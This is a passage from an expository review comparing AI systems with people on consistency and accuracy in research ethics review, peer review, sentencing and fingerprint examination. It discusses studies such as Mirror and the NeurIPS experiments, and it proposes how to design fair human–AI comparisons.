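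Board members may also be poorly equipped to check an AI's output. In *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025), Seah says that doctors can use their medical training to evaluate an AI's advice, whereas many boards have no ethicist or moral philosopher. That is a fair worry, but the same gap must already limit how well members can question one another's ethical arguments.

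Brian Earp, another co-author, asked in the same article who is ultimately responsible if the AI misses something important. The chair of a research ethics committee, writing in The Conversation, argues that AI may analyse a protocol and recommend a course of action, but that adopting the recommendation is always a human decision. This makes the committee formally responsible, but that doesn't help much when members had no practical way to notice what the AI left out. Grohmann adds that a model may interpret the same proposal differently each time, which makes its work harder to audit, though human reviewers vary as well. Grohmann's own tool avoids some of these problems because it advises researchers before they apply and plays no part in the committee's review.

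Official bodies have been cautious. Seah said in November 2025 that boards were not yet using generative AI to support their reviews, and expected commercial boards to be the first. The Animals in Science Committee's *Generative AI in animals in science* (2026), a letter to a UK minister about animal research, lists many of the same possible uses, including reminding reviewers of relevant past cases. The committee endorsed none of them and advised reserving judgment. Its main worry about quality was that a single invented reference could have disastrous consequences if someone used it to justify a licence.

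### Checking files against rules

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror*, went further than a proposal and built a system. Its main mode is for expedited review of minimal-risk studies, where much of the work is checking an application against written rules. It works in three steps:

1. **Extracting the rules.** Software splits regulations and guidelines into clauses and rewrites each requirement in four parts: a condition, a responsible person, a word such as "must", and an action. One rule might be "if participants are children / the researcher / must / obtain a guardian's consent". The software merges duplicates and sorts the rules by type of research. Experts then correct the conditions, which are the part most prone to error.
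2. **Matching them to a file.** The system works out what type of study the application describes and who is involved, then retrieves every rule that applies to them. It doesn't narrow the list to the most relevant rules, because overlooking a rule is worse than checking one too many.
3. **Checking the evidence.** For each rule, the system searches the application for 20 relevant passages and keeps the best five. A language model reads them, decides whether the application complies, and gives its reasons.

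For the last step, the team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on about 41,000 questions and answers drawn from ethics books, papers and regulations.

The team tested the system on 100 real applications with identifying details removed. Experts had marked the rules that each application broke. The table compares Mirror with general-purpose models, both on their own and inside the same three-step pipeline. The last column is calculated from the other two.

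| | Violations found | Flags that were correct | False flags per 100 actual violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, unaided | 15% | 22% | 54 |
| GPT-4.1, in the pipeline | 63% | 68% | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3, unaided | 18% | 33% | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3, in the pipeline | 46% | 85% | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B, unaided | 12% | 18% | 55 |
| Qwen3-8B, in the pipeline | 55% | 61% | 36 |
| Mirror | 94% | 76% | 29 |

Mirror is Qwen3-8B with extra training, so the Qwen3-8B rows help explain its result. The pipeline raised the share of violations found from 12% to 55%, and the training raised it further to 94%.

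The unaided scores are harder to interpret because those models received the application without the rules, which committee members can consult. The models had to guess which requirements the experts had in mind, so GPT-4.1's 15% is a poor guide to what it would find if given the rules.

It is also unclear whether a stronger model would need the special training. In a separate test of ethics questions, Mirror's best score was 76%, even though it had trained on other questions from the same collection. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general-purpose model that reasons step by step, scored 83%. Ding and colleagues did not report how DeepSeek-R1 performed on the 100 applications. If a strong general-purpose model could match Mirror inside the pipeline, committees could skip the expensive training that Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend and would only need to maintain a good database of rules.

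The 94% also depends on the experts' marks being right. If Mirror found a violation that the experts had missed, it counted as a false flag, and a violation that both missed didn't count at all. Ding and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with one another, which would help show how far to trust their marks. They acknowledge that most of the applications were fairly standard life-science studies, with few of the high-risk trials or sensitive social research projects that committees find hardest.

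Most importantly, no one scored a human committee on these applications. A good committee might have found nearly all the violations or only half. The boards that approved badly designed studies in Goldman and Katz's 1982 experiment reviewed different proposals under different rules, so their failures can't be used as a baseline for Mirror.

Mirror's second mode imitates a full committee. Six AI agents play an ethicist, a life scientist, a doctor, a lawyer, a specialist in the field and a member of the public. Each reviews the proposal alone under ten headings, such as consent and data protection. They then discuss their concerns with a seventh agent that plays the lead researcher, and an eighth writes up whatever remains unresolved.

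The team tried this mode on ten proposals that senior ethics experts had invented. Experts compared its reports with other systems' reports on the same proposals, but didn't score them. Ding and colleagues describe two of the cases. In a family study of an inherited disease, Mirror flagged that genetic tests might reveal that a child was not biologically related to a parent, which the other systems missed. In a trial of a traditional herbal formula, its report included a question about whether anyone had checked each ingredient for toxicity, while the other systems reported no major concerns.

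Both questions were useful, but the agent playing the researcher couldn't answer either, which is partly why Mirror recorded them as unresolved. A real researcher might have had the toxicity data. The paper also describes the rival systems as single reviewers in one place and as using the same committee arrangement in another, so it is hard to tell whether the discussion between agents or the ethics training made the difference.

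### Smaller tests

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to detect ethical concerns in medical research* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2024) tested four general-purpose language models on a narrower task. The models were given seven case studies and asked about specific topics, including vulnerable participants, consent, risks and the use of a placebo. They answered every question, and their answers were mostly similar. A single question sometimes produced weak answers about whether a placebo was suitable, what the risks were and how to reduce them, but asking several questions produced better ones.

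Asking a model whether a placebo is justified is useful to a reviewer who already suspects a problem, but the question tells the model where to look. A committee has to notice the problem without a prompt, and a user who doesn't know that the model's first answer was weak has no reason to ask again. The models also wrote consent forms for the seven studies. The forms contained all the basic elements, but some used jargon or failed to state potential risks, faults a committee should catch.

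*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested a more routine task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot used 32 set questions to check the participant information sheets from six clinical trial applications against the UK Health Research Authority's standards. Two reviewers, who did not know which model had written each answer, rated 78% of Claude's answers "very good", compared with 57% for ChatGPT and 45% for Copilot. Claude was also the fastest, at about seven minutes, and made up the least information. The study did not score the staff who usually do these checks, so it compares the models only with each other.

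In a Japanese study, *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o give the same answer each time. They used one mock protocol and consent form for a cancer drug trial, asked the models to extract the trial's aims, its design, and its risks and benefits to participants, and repeated each task ten times. GPT-4o summarised the aims fully correctly in eight of the ten runs and GPT-4 in three. The other summaries were partly correct. Both models were right every time on the other tasks.

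GPT-4o's consistency depended heavily on how the researchers worded the request. When they told it which sections to read and how to set out its answer, it listed the same two benefits in all ten runs. When they only asked it to act as a reviewer and extract the benefits, it listed three to eight. Some of the extra items, such as protection of personal information and compensation for health risks, are safeguards rather than benefits. A committee that counted them as benefits could approve a riskier study than it should.

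Fukataki and colleagues called a model's reproducibility "high" if at least eight of its ten answers matched the protocol fully or partly. This is closer to a measure of accuracy than of consistency, since ten answers could each be partly right in a different way and still count as highly reproducible. A single assessor graded all the answers, and none of the tasks required an ethical judgment.

### Two ethicists and ten AI reports

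*Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj) is the only one of these studies that directly compared AI reviews with human ones. Its test case was a real proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora Kids", children who promote beauty products online. Two experienced ethicists reviewed the proposal separately. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times, with nearly the same instructions. The researchers then recorded which issues each of the 12 reports raised.

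One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten, but they had only three in common: biased data, privacy and the vulnerability of the children. All ten AI reports covered those three, as well as whether the researchers could justify not asking for consent, which only one ethicist mentioned.

On this proposal, two different AI models agreed with each other more than two ethicists did. The AI reports raised an average of 7.6 issues each. Two reports from the same model had about six in common, and a GPT-4o report and a Claude report had an average of 5.7 in common. The ethicists raised an average of 7.5 issues and shared three. Comparing the ethicists with two different models is fairer than comparing them with repeated runs of one model, but the comparison is still rough because it rests on two people and one proposal.

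Greater agreement may not mean better reviews. Hey and colleagues suspect that the models raised about eight issues each time because of the usual length of their answers, not because the proposal had eight problems. One ethicist asked whether a study of public videos counted as research on human subjects, which affects which rules apply, but none of the ten AI reports did. Seven AI reports discussed data security, which neither ethicist mentioned. That could be a useful catch, or it could be a needless demand, since the researchers had already promised in the proposal to store the data securely. The study had no reference answer to settle this.

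Newer models have replaced almost all of those in these tests, including the ones in Mirror. Such results can go out of date quickly: GPT-4 produced three correct summaries, and GPT-4o produced eight. *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research* is an extreme case. The 2025 study used a version of ChatGPT from early 2023 that couldn't handle a full research plan, so each scenario had to be cut to 100 words or fewer. Failures in these tests are therefore weak evidence about current models. The successes are more informative, though a newer model still needs its own test.

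### The missing experiment

This evidence doesn't show whether AI is more or less reliable than a committee. Most studies of committees compared their verdicts, whereas Mirror's main test measured how many marked violations a system found and didn't ask it for a verdict. The Sephora Kids study gave people and AI the same proposal, but only two people reviewed it, they never met to discuss it, and nobody could say which of their concerns were correct.

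Research has been slow partly because study protocols are confidential, as Fukataki and colleagues note, so researchers can't upload them to a commercial chatbot without permission. Grohmann suspects that many ethics professionals are also unwilling to consider using AI. Researchers could still experiment with invented proposals, or with real ones whose authors agree.

An experiment could compare the two by giving the same proposals to many committees and several AI models. The organisers could prepare 60 proposals, each in a sound version and a version with one planted flaw. Each flaw should be one that few reviewers would dispute once it was pointed out, such as a drug dose ten times too high, a consent form that omits a serious risk described in the protocol, or a sample too small to answer the research question. The flaws should also vary in severity, and missing a dangerous dose should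 count for more than missing a vague sentence.

The two versions are necessary because reviewers often make the same comments whatever they read. Suppose 70% of committees ask for more information about risks when the consent form omits a risk, but 40% ask for it when the form is complete. The flaw then accounts for only 30 of the 70 percentage points. The sound versions also show how often reviewers reject a proposal that has nothing seriously wrong with it.

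Each proposal could go to eight committees, four for each version. That makes 480 reviews, which 40 committees, nearly half of those in the UK, could complete in a year by each taking one extra proposal a month. Committees would agree in advance to receive test proposals without knowing which ones they were, and the organisers would answer their questions with standard replies, as Gale and colleagues did. A few proposals could return to the same committee months later, with the drug and the hospital renamed, to measure how consistent each committee is with itself.

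Five AI models could each review both versions of every proposal ten times, for a total of 6,000 reviews. They should get the same guidance as the committees and be able to ask the same questions. Testing 60 flaws is better than testing 30 with twice as many reviews of each proposal. If committees found 60% of flaws and a model found 80%, and each kind of reviewer either always or never noticed a given flaw, the standard error of that 20-point gap would be about 12 points with 30 flaws and 8 points with 60, however many times the model reviewed each proposal.

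Graders would then score all the reviews in a common format, without knowing which came from AI. They would need three main scores:

- **Flaws found**, weighted by severity.
- **Needless demands**, meaning requests that would delay the study without protecting anyone. Otherwise a model could score well by listing every conceivable concern.
- **Agreement**, measured between committees, between repeated runs of one model, and between different models.

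The proposals could also include some contested questions, such as opt-out consent. Since these have no agreed right answer, the graders would score them only for agreement.

Studies should report their results flaw by flaw, because the same average can hide different risks. Suppose any one committee has a 60% chance of catching each flaw, while a model always catches the same 60% of flaws and always misses the rest. Their average scores are identical, and the model is perfectly consistent. But if every committee came to rely on that model, the flaws it misses would get through everywhere. The gaps in the model's reviews would also be easier to fix, because a developer who knew the model always missed dosing errors could add a check for them.

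A further group of committees should review the proposals with an AI report to consult, which is what Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend. If these committees caught more planted flaws than the others without making many more needless demands, that would be good evidence for the recommendation, even if the AI alone did worse than a committee.

Collecting the committees' reviews would be the slow and expensive part, and recruiting committees would be hard, since most of those asked to take part in the WHEAT exercise declined. But the organisers would need to collect reviews only once every few years. If they kept the proposals secret so that no model could train on them, they could test each new model on the same set within days of its release.

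## How much do judges, peer reviewers and forensic examiners disagree, and does AI disagree less?

Judges, insurance staff and peer reviewers often reach different decisions on the same case, while fingerprint examiners are much more consistent. Language models tend to agree with one another more than people do when the task is to give a score or a short verdict on fixed facts. On longer legal work, though, the same model can give contradictory answers from one run to the next. These professions are easier to study than ethics review because many people can each assess the same case alone, whereas an ethics committee has to meet. In fingerprint work, researchers can also know the right answer.

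### Insurance quotes and prison sentences

Kahneman later developed his work on noise audits into a book, *Noise* (2021), with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Its best-known audit took place at an insurance company, where underwriters independently priced the same policies and claims adjusters independently valued the same claims. The median difference was 55% between underwriters and 43% between adjusters, according to *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021). When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected, the most common answer was 10%, according to Econlib's review of the book. At an investment firm, analysts who valued one company from the same accounts differed by an average of 44%, Sibony said in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*.

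Similar research on criminal sentencing is much older. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), 50 federal judges in the north-eastern US read the same case reports and chose a sentence for each defendant. Twenty of these were real reports that represented the courts' usual work, with names and other details changed. In the most serious case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Twelve of the 45 sentences in that case were 15 years or more and another 12 were eight years or less, so a few extreme judges don't explain the spread. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether to send the defendant to prison. Experienced judges disagreed as much as new ones.

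Parole would have reduced these differences, but in the most serious case the earliest possible release still ranged from one year to six years and eight months.

Judges can disagree in two ways. Some may be harsher than others overall, or they may react differently to particular cases, so that one is hard on fraud and lenient on robbery while another does the reverse. Kahneman and his co-authors call the first kind of disagreement level noise and the second pattern noise. Partridge and Eldridge found very few judges who were consistently harsh or consistently lenient, which points to pattern noise.

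*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analysed the sentences that 208 federal judges gave to the same 16 imaginary offenders, each described by seven facts, such as the crime, the offender's record and the amount of money involved. The average prison term was seven years. The facts of the case explained 45% of the variation in prison terms, and judges' general harshness explained 21%. Another 23% came from judges giving different weight to the same fact, above all to whether the crime was bank robbery or fraud. Differences between judges therefore explained about 44% of the variation, almost as much as the facts of the case. The paper's figures imply that judges' average sentences had a standard deviation of about 2.7 years.

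Seven facts are far fewer than a judge has in court, and Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that more information might have reduced the disagreement. Data from real courts avoid this problem. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, a report by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, covers 873 judges who sentenced about 300,000 people between 2016 and 2020. No two judges sentenced the same person, but most courthouses assign cases at random, so judges in one building should have similar caseloads. In half of the 159 courthouses, the median sentences of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 16 months or more. The difference was zero in seven courthouses and more than 60 months in five. TRAC cautions that such differences don't prove that any sentence was unjustified.

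The gap between the two most extreme judges also overstates the difference a typical defendant faces, particularly in a large courthouse. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) quotes an estimate for 1986–87 that put the expected difference between two typical judges' average sentences at about 17%, or 4.9 months. But comparing averages misses pattern noise, since two judges could have identical averages and still disagree about every defendant, so the court data probably understate disagreement. The imaginary cases may overstate it.

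Rules seem to reduce disagreement between judges. According to strategy+business, variation between judges fell significantly after Congress introduced mandatory sentencing ranges in the 1980s, and the disparity doubled after the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in 2005.

### Fingerprint examiners

None of these sentencing studies gave the same judge the same case twice, so they could not measure how much a judge's sentences vary when the case stays the same. *Noise* calls this variation within one person "occasion noise". Clancy and colleagues illustrate it with three invented judges who each sentence identical cases on three occasions. One gives five years every time, while another gives three years, then four, then two.

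Two fingerprint studies by Ulery and colleagues measured how often examiners disagreed with each other and, separately, how often they disagreed with their own earlier decisions. In the first, published in 2011, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. Each pair consisted of a partial print like those found at crime scenes and a clear print from a known person, and the researchers knew whether both came from the same finger. Examiners could declare a match, rule one out or call the comparison inconclusive.

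In one test, fingerprint examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of examiners made at least one error of this kind. This imbalance suits a criminal court, since a false match can help convict an innocent person, but a single accuracy figure would have hidden it. Examiners could avoid both kinds of error by calling a difficult pair inconclusive. They also knew they were being tested, so their error rates in everyday work may be higher.

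About seven months later, 72 of the examiners each judged 25 of their pairs again. They repeated 89% of their matches and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the decisions that changed became inconclusive. The retest included four pairs that examiners had falsely matched the first time, and they repeated none of those errors, which suggests that the errors were slips. They repeated 30% of their missed matches. If misses were random, only about 7.5% should have recurred, so the same examiner must reliably misjudge some pairs.

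A second examiner working independently would have caught every false match in the 2011 study, because no two examiners made the same one. A second examiner would be less likely to catch a missed match, because several examiners missed some of the same ones. Studies that report only the rate of agreement don't show whether examiners make the same errors or different ones.

### Did parole judges grow harsher before meals?

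The most famous example of occasion noise is probably exaggerated. Danziger and colleagues (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, most of them on requests for parole. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. Many people concluded that hungry or tired judges turn prisoners down.

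That conclusion requires the cases heard late in a session to be as strong as those heard early. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable in an American courthouse, but in a reply published the same year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported that the order of the Israeli cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. If a session began with prisoners who had lawyers and ended with those who didn't, the success rate would fall by about 20 percentage points even if hunger had no effect on the judges.

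A fall of 20 points is much smaller than one of 65. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for lawyers. But scheduling can also produce a fall, because favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five. If judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will tend to be quick refusals. Glöckner (2016) simulated this and concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect of breaks. Hunger may still have some influence, but these data don't show how much.

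Because the 65-point fall is disputed, using it as the human standard in comparisons with AI will make AI, which doesn't get hungry, look much better than the evidence justifies.

### Two committees for the same paper

Peer review is the closest parallel to ethics review, because in both a group of experts judges a written document, usually without an agreed right answer. The main test comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its organisers sent 166 submissions to two committees, neither of which knew the other's decisions.

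| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejects | 21 | 101 |

The two NeurIPS committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees that accepted the same shares of papers at random would have agreed on about 61%, so kappa was about 0.33. Kappa was 0.29 for the three English ethics committees that reviewed the same 18 applications.

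The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and again about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had rerun the process. The organisers' analysis suggested that decisions at a more selective conference would be even more arbitrary.

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked what became of the papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no correlation with citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at picking out the best ones. Citations are a rough guide to quality, but this conclusion fits the counts in the table, where the committees agreed on most rejections and far fewer acceptances.

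The NeurIPS result is easier to excuse than disagreement between ethics committees. A conference has limited places, so it has to reject some sound papers, and it may not matter much which ones. An ethics committee has no quota, so if two committees disagree about whether a trial is safe enough, either one is stopping useful research or the other is exposing people to a risk they shouldn't face.

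### AI peer reviewers

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI reviewer with the human reviewers in the 2021 experiment. The team built this Automated Reviewer to grade papers that another part of their system had written. A language model reviews each paper five times, and a further step weighs the five reviews and decides whether to accept the paper. The team tested the reviewer on human-written papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference, and treated the conference's decisions as the correct answers.

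They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would reject. Tossing a coin scores 50%.

| | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS committees, 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 45% | 17% |
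| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The 69% may be slightly too high, because the model's training data could have included those papers and their outcomes. On the 2025 papers, which appeared after its training ended, the model's score equalled the human score.

The Automated Reviewer and a second human committee get equal scores, but the AI accepts too many papers and the humans accept slightly too few. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and its committee accepts 320, close to ICLR's acceptance rate in 2025. At the error rates in the table, a second human committee would accept about 270 papers, and the Automated Reviewer would accept about 620. A conference with 320 places would need to give the AI a much stricter cutoff, which would also make it reject more of the papers the committee accepted.

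The human and AI scores also come from different papers at different conferences. If borderline papers were more common at NeurIPS, its committees had a harder task than the AI. Neither could realistically be expected to score 100%, because they were scored against the decisions of one committee, and another committee would have made many of those decisions differently. The result is good evidence that an AI system can predict a conference's decisions about as well as a second committee might, but it doesn't show which is better at recognising good research.

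*Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom, 2026) compared how people and AI scored the same abstracts. ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored all 160 abstracts submitted to a research event at a children's hospital. Fourteen senior researchers split up the abstracts, with two scoring each one. The researchers and the models used the same form, which had seven criteria marked from 1 to 5.

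The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between abstracts rather than differences between raters. For the overall score, it was 0.80 among the three models. This is the reliability of the three models' average, and the equivalent for a single model is about 0.57. Agreement between the models and the human reviewers was lower, at 0.38 to 0.55 depending on the model. Gemini and the human reviewers had almost no agreement (0.06) on whether an abstract's subject mattered beyond its own field.

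The models were therefore more consistent with one another than with people, but this doesn't make them better judges of abstracts. When two human reviewers gave an abstract different scores, no model could match both, so noise among the people lowers the models' agreement with them. The models also had an advantage in consistency because they received abstracts in batches of ten and could compare them, while one human reviewer scored only a single abstract. The models still showed some level noise, meaning differences in overall severity, with Gemini the most generous and Claude the strictest.

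High agreement can also come from giving nearly every case the same answer. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 300 manuscripts to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Human reviewers for three ophthalmology journals had recommended rejecting 73% of the manuscripts, while each model recommended rejecting 2%.

Besides being lenient, the models wrote comments that barely distinguished good papers from bad, so an editor could not get useful decisions from their reviews by changing the cutoff for acceptance. Two assessors who didn't know who had written the comments rated them from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). Human reviewers' comments averaged 0.24 on papers that the editor accepted and −1.05 on papers that the editor rejected, while GPT-4o's averaged −0.06 and −0.02. GPT-4o also mentioned "novelty" in its reviews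 of 75% of the manuscripts.

The study favours the human reviewers in one respect, because the editor presumably read their comments before deciding. The models' instructions also didn't mention that the journals accept only 20% to 25% of papers. Both models are now far out of date, so the study is weak evidence about current AI. It is still a good reason to check whether an AI system that appears consistent changes its answers when it should.

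Conferences have also used AI to assist reviewers. In a randomised trial at ICLR in 2025, an AI system suggested improvements to more than 20,000 human reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. Liu and colleagues note that many found the feedback helpful. But more helpful reviews don't necessarily lead to more agreement about which papers to accept. A conference could test this by sending some papers to two committees with AI help and others to two committees without it.

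### AI judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes trial. Other researchers had earlier given the same case to 31 US federal judges. They had written versions of the file that differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent (earlier rulings on similar questions). Comparing the decisions across versions shows how much each factor mattered.

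Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, while the reverse was true of the judges. Law students in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge, and none worked.

Only 31 judges were split among four versions of the case, about eight per version, so the size of the sympathy effect is uncertain. The study also reveals little about noise, because each judge decided only one version and we can't tell whether they would have decided it the same way a month later.

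A second experiment bears more directly on consistency. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute, which courts settle by following fairly technical rules. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture that Posner gave in April 2026, the human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, whereas the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. It is hard to see a good reason for the judges' mistakes.

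The largest of these comparisons is *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), which covers about 50,000 decisions in six experiments. Three models and a range of people, including judges, decided short invented cases in which a legal rule and fairness supported opposite outcomes. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's.

These results seem to support the old claim, made by Sunstein (2022) in *Governing by Algorithm?*, that "algorithms eliminate noise." Sibony made the same point to McKinsey Quarterly, adding that it holds as long as the algorithm doesn't change. The claim is true of a fixed formula, such as a score calculated from a defendant's age and past convictions, but not of language models, which usually pick their words partly at random. Developers also replace these models every few months, so a court could get one answer in March and another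 in June.

In the study described in National Law Review, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic performed the same legal tasks 1,000 times each, with settings chosen to make the answers as consistent as possible. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Task | Complex version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on legal knowledge | 97–100% consistent | 97–100% |
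| Applying the law to new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Finding and citing relevant authorities | under 26% | 21–75% |

This result need not contradict Katz and Zamir, because the two studies tested different things. A model deciding a short case has only a few verdicts to choose from. In the repeated tests, two answers to a complex task counted as consistent only if both the conclusion and the reasoning matched. People might also do badly by that standard, since ethics committees that gave the same opinion on a study often raised different concerns. No one asked lawyers to repeat these tasks, so the percentages can't show whether people are more consistent than the models.

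The study's author argues that AI gives lawyers a second type of inconsistency to manage, because AI answers vary at random, whereas human inconsistency tends to follow patterns with physical and psychological causes, such as tiredness. Random variation is easy to reduce by asking the model several times and taking the majority answer. If a model reaches the same verdict in 80% of its runs, the majority verdict of five runs will match it about 94% of the time. A court can't do this with a judge, who would remember the earlier trials. Repetition doesn't help, though, if the model's usual verdict is wrong.

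### When judges depart from the rule

Although GPT-4o was more consistent than the judges, Posner and Saran don't consider it the better judge. They argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They also argue that because GPT-4o decided like the students, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

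The argument based on students is weaker than it looks. Professionals are surely better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness, but that doesn't mean they are better in every way they differ. They may just have more freedom to act on sympathy, because nobody grades their work. A sympathetic description of someone convicted of war crimes could be a reason for a shorter sentence, but it isn't an obvious reason to decide an appeal differently.

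The broader claim, that good judges sometimes depart from rules, is more convincing, but whether doing so makes them more accurate depends on how well they choose the exceptions. Suppose a rule gives a bad result in ten cases out of 100. A model that always applies the rule is wrong ten times. A judge who makes an exception in eight of those ten cases, but also in nine of the other 90, is wrong 11 times. If the judge makes only three unnecessary exceptions, he or she is wrong only five times. We can't tell from the experiments so far whether judges' exceptions make them more or less accurate than a machine, because nobody has established which cases deserve an exception.

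Researchers could still test whether judges agree on when to make exceptions to a rule. If judges share good reasons for departing from it, they should mostly do so in the same cases. The sentencing studies give little reason to expect this, because judges with wide discretion used it so differently that a defendant's sentence depended heavily on who imposed it. A defendant assigned to a strict judge doesn't benefit from another judge's willingness to make exceptions.

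AI models have a different problem with exceptions. When Katz and Zamir told models to follow the law, the models largely ignored fairness, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the legal rules. People balanced the two. Asking a model to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made it somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people. A court that used such a model would get consistent decisions, but whoever wrote the instructions would have already decided the hardest question, whether to put the law or fairness first, for every case.

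For cases that call for this kind of discretion, Katz proposes judging AI decisions on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness, according to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*. If sensitivity means responding to facts that should matter, GPT-4o lacked it when reviewing eye-medicine papers, and Posner and Saran value it in judges.

Posner also prefers people because we can argue with them. The lecture report quotes him as saying of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." He doubts that the reasons an AI gives for a decision are what produced it. But he says judges' published opinions don't reveal how they really decide, so this objection applies to people too. Arguing with a judge is only useful if the judge has stated the real grounds for the decision.

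Some judges apply a rule they think is bad rather than quietly departing from it. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), Norton and Rapoport discuss what a judge should do when the law requires a result that would set a bad precedent. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, would follow the law anyway, and might add a footnote to the decision urging the higher court to reconsider. The parties then get the result they would expect from the rule, and the objection goes to a court that can change the rule for everyone.

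## How should a comparison between AI and people be designed?

Researchers comparing an AI system with people choose which people take part, which cases both sides judge, what help each side gets and how to score errors. Any of these choices can change which side looks better. A hospital deciding whether software should read its X-rays needs to test the software on X-rays like its own, against the people who read them now.

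Many researchers never test people. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from leading conferences and found that only 32.4% included a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of people on the same task. Without one, researchers can easily assume that people would get everything right. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for this bias of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

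People often fall short of perfect scores on the benchmarks used to test AI. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, ethics and social situations. The participants' answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. An AI system that scored 80% would beat these participants, but it would look worse than people if we assumed people were perfect. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. People judging whether a remark was supportive matched the official answers 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

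### Which people?

The comparator can be average practitioners, the best specialists, or whoever would otherwise make the decision.

Comparing AI with the average practitioner suits a health service that wants to know how using AI would change its error rate over thousands of cases. But practitioners can differ greatly from the average, so a patient with a good doctor might be worse off after a change that helps most patients.

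Comparing AI with the best specialists shows whether it can improve on the best work now available. But few patients see those specialists, so AI that does worse than them could still prevent many errors. If researchers pick the best person by their score on the test itself, they also tend to pick someone who was lucky. Suppose ten equally skilled doctors each have an 80% chance of getting any case right. On a test of 100 cases, they will average about 80, but the top scorer will typically get about 86. An AI system with the same skill would then seem about six points worse than the best doctor. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the specialists before the test.

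For most practical decisions, the best comparator is whoever would otherwise decide. That may be a junior doctor on a night shift, a person who already uses AI, or nobody. A clinic with no radiologist and a large teaching hospital could therefore both be right to reach opposite conclusions about the same software. However, a weak comparator can make mediocre AI look like progress when better staff training would have helped more, so it is worth testing some specialists as well to show how much room for improvement remains.

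Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, gives an example of a weak comparator. Researchers took 195 exchanges from a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions from the public, and put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. This is poor evidence about how doctors answer their own patients, but it is a fair comparison for someone whose only alternative is Reddit.

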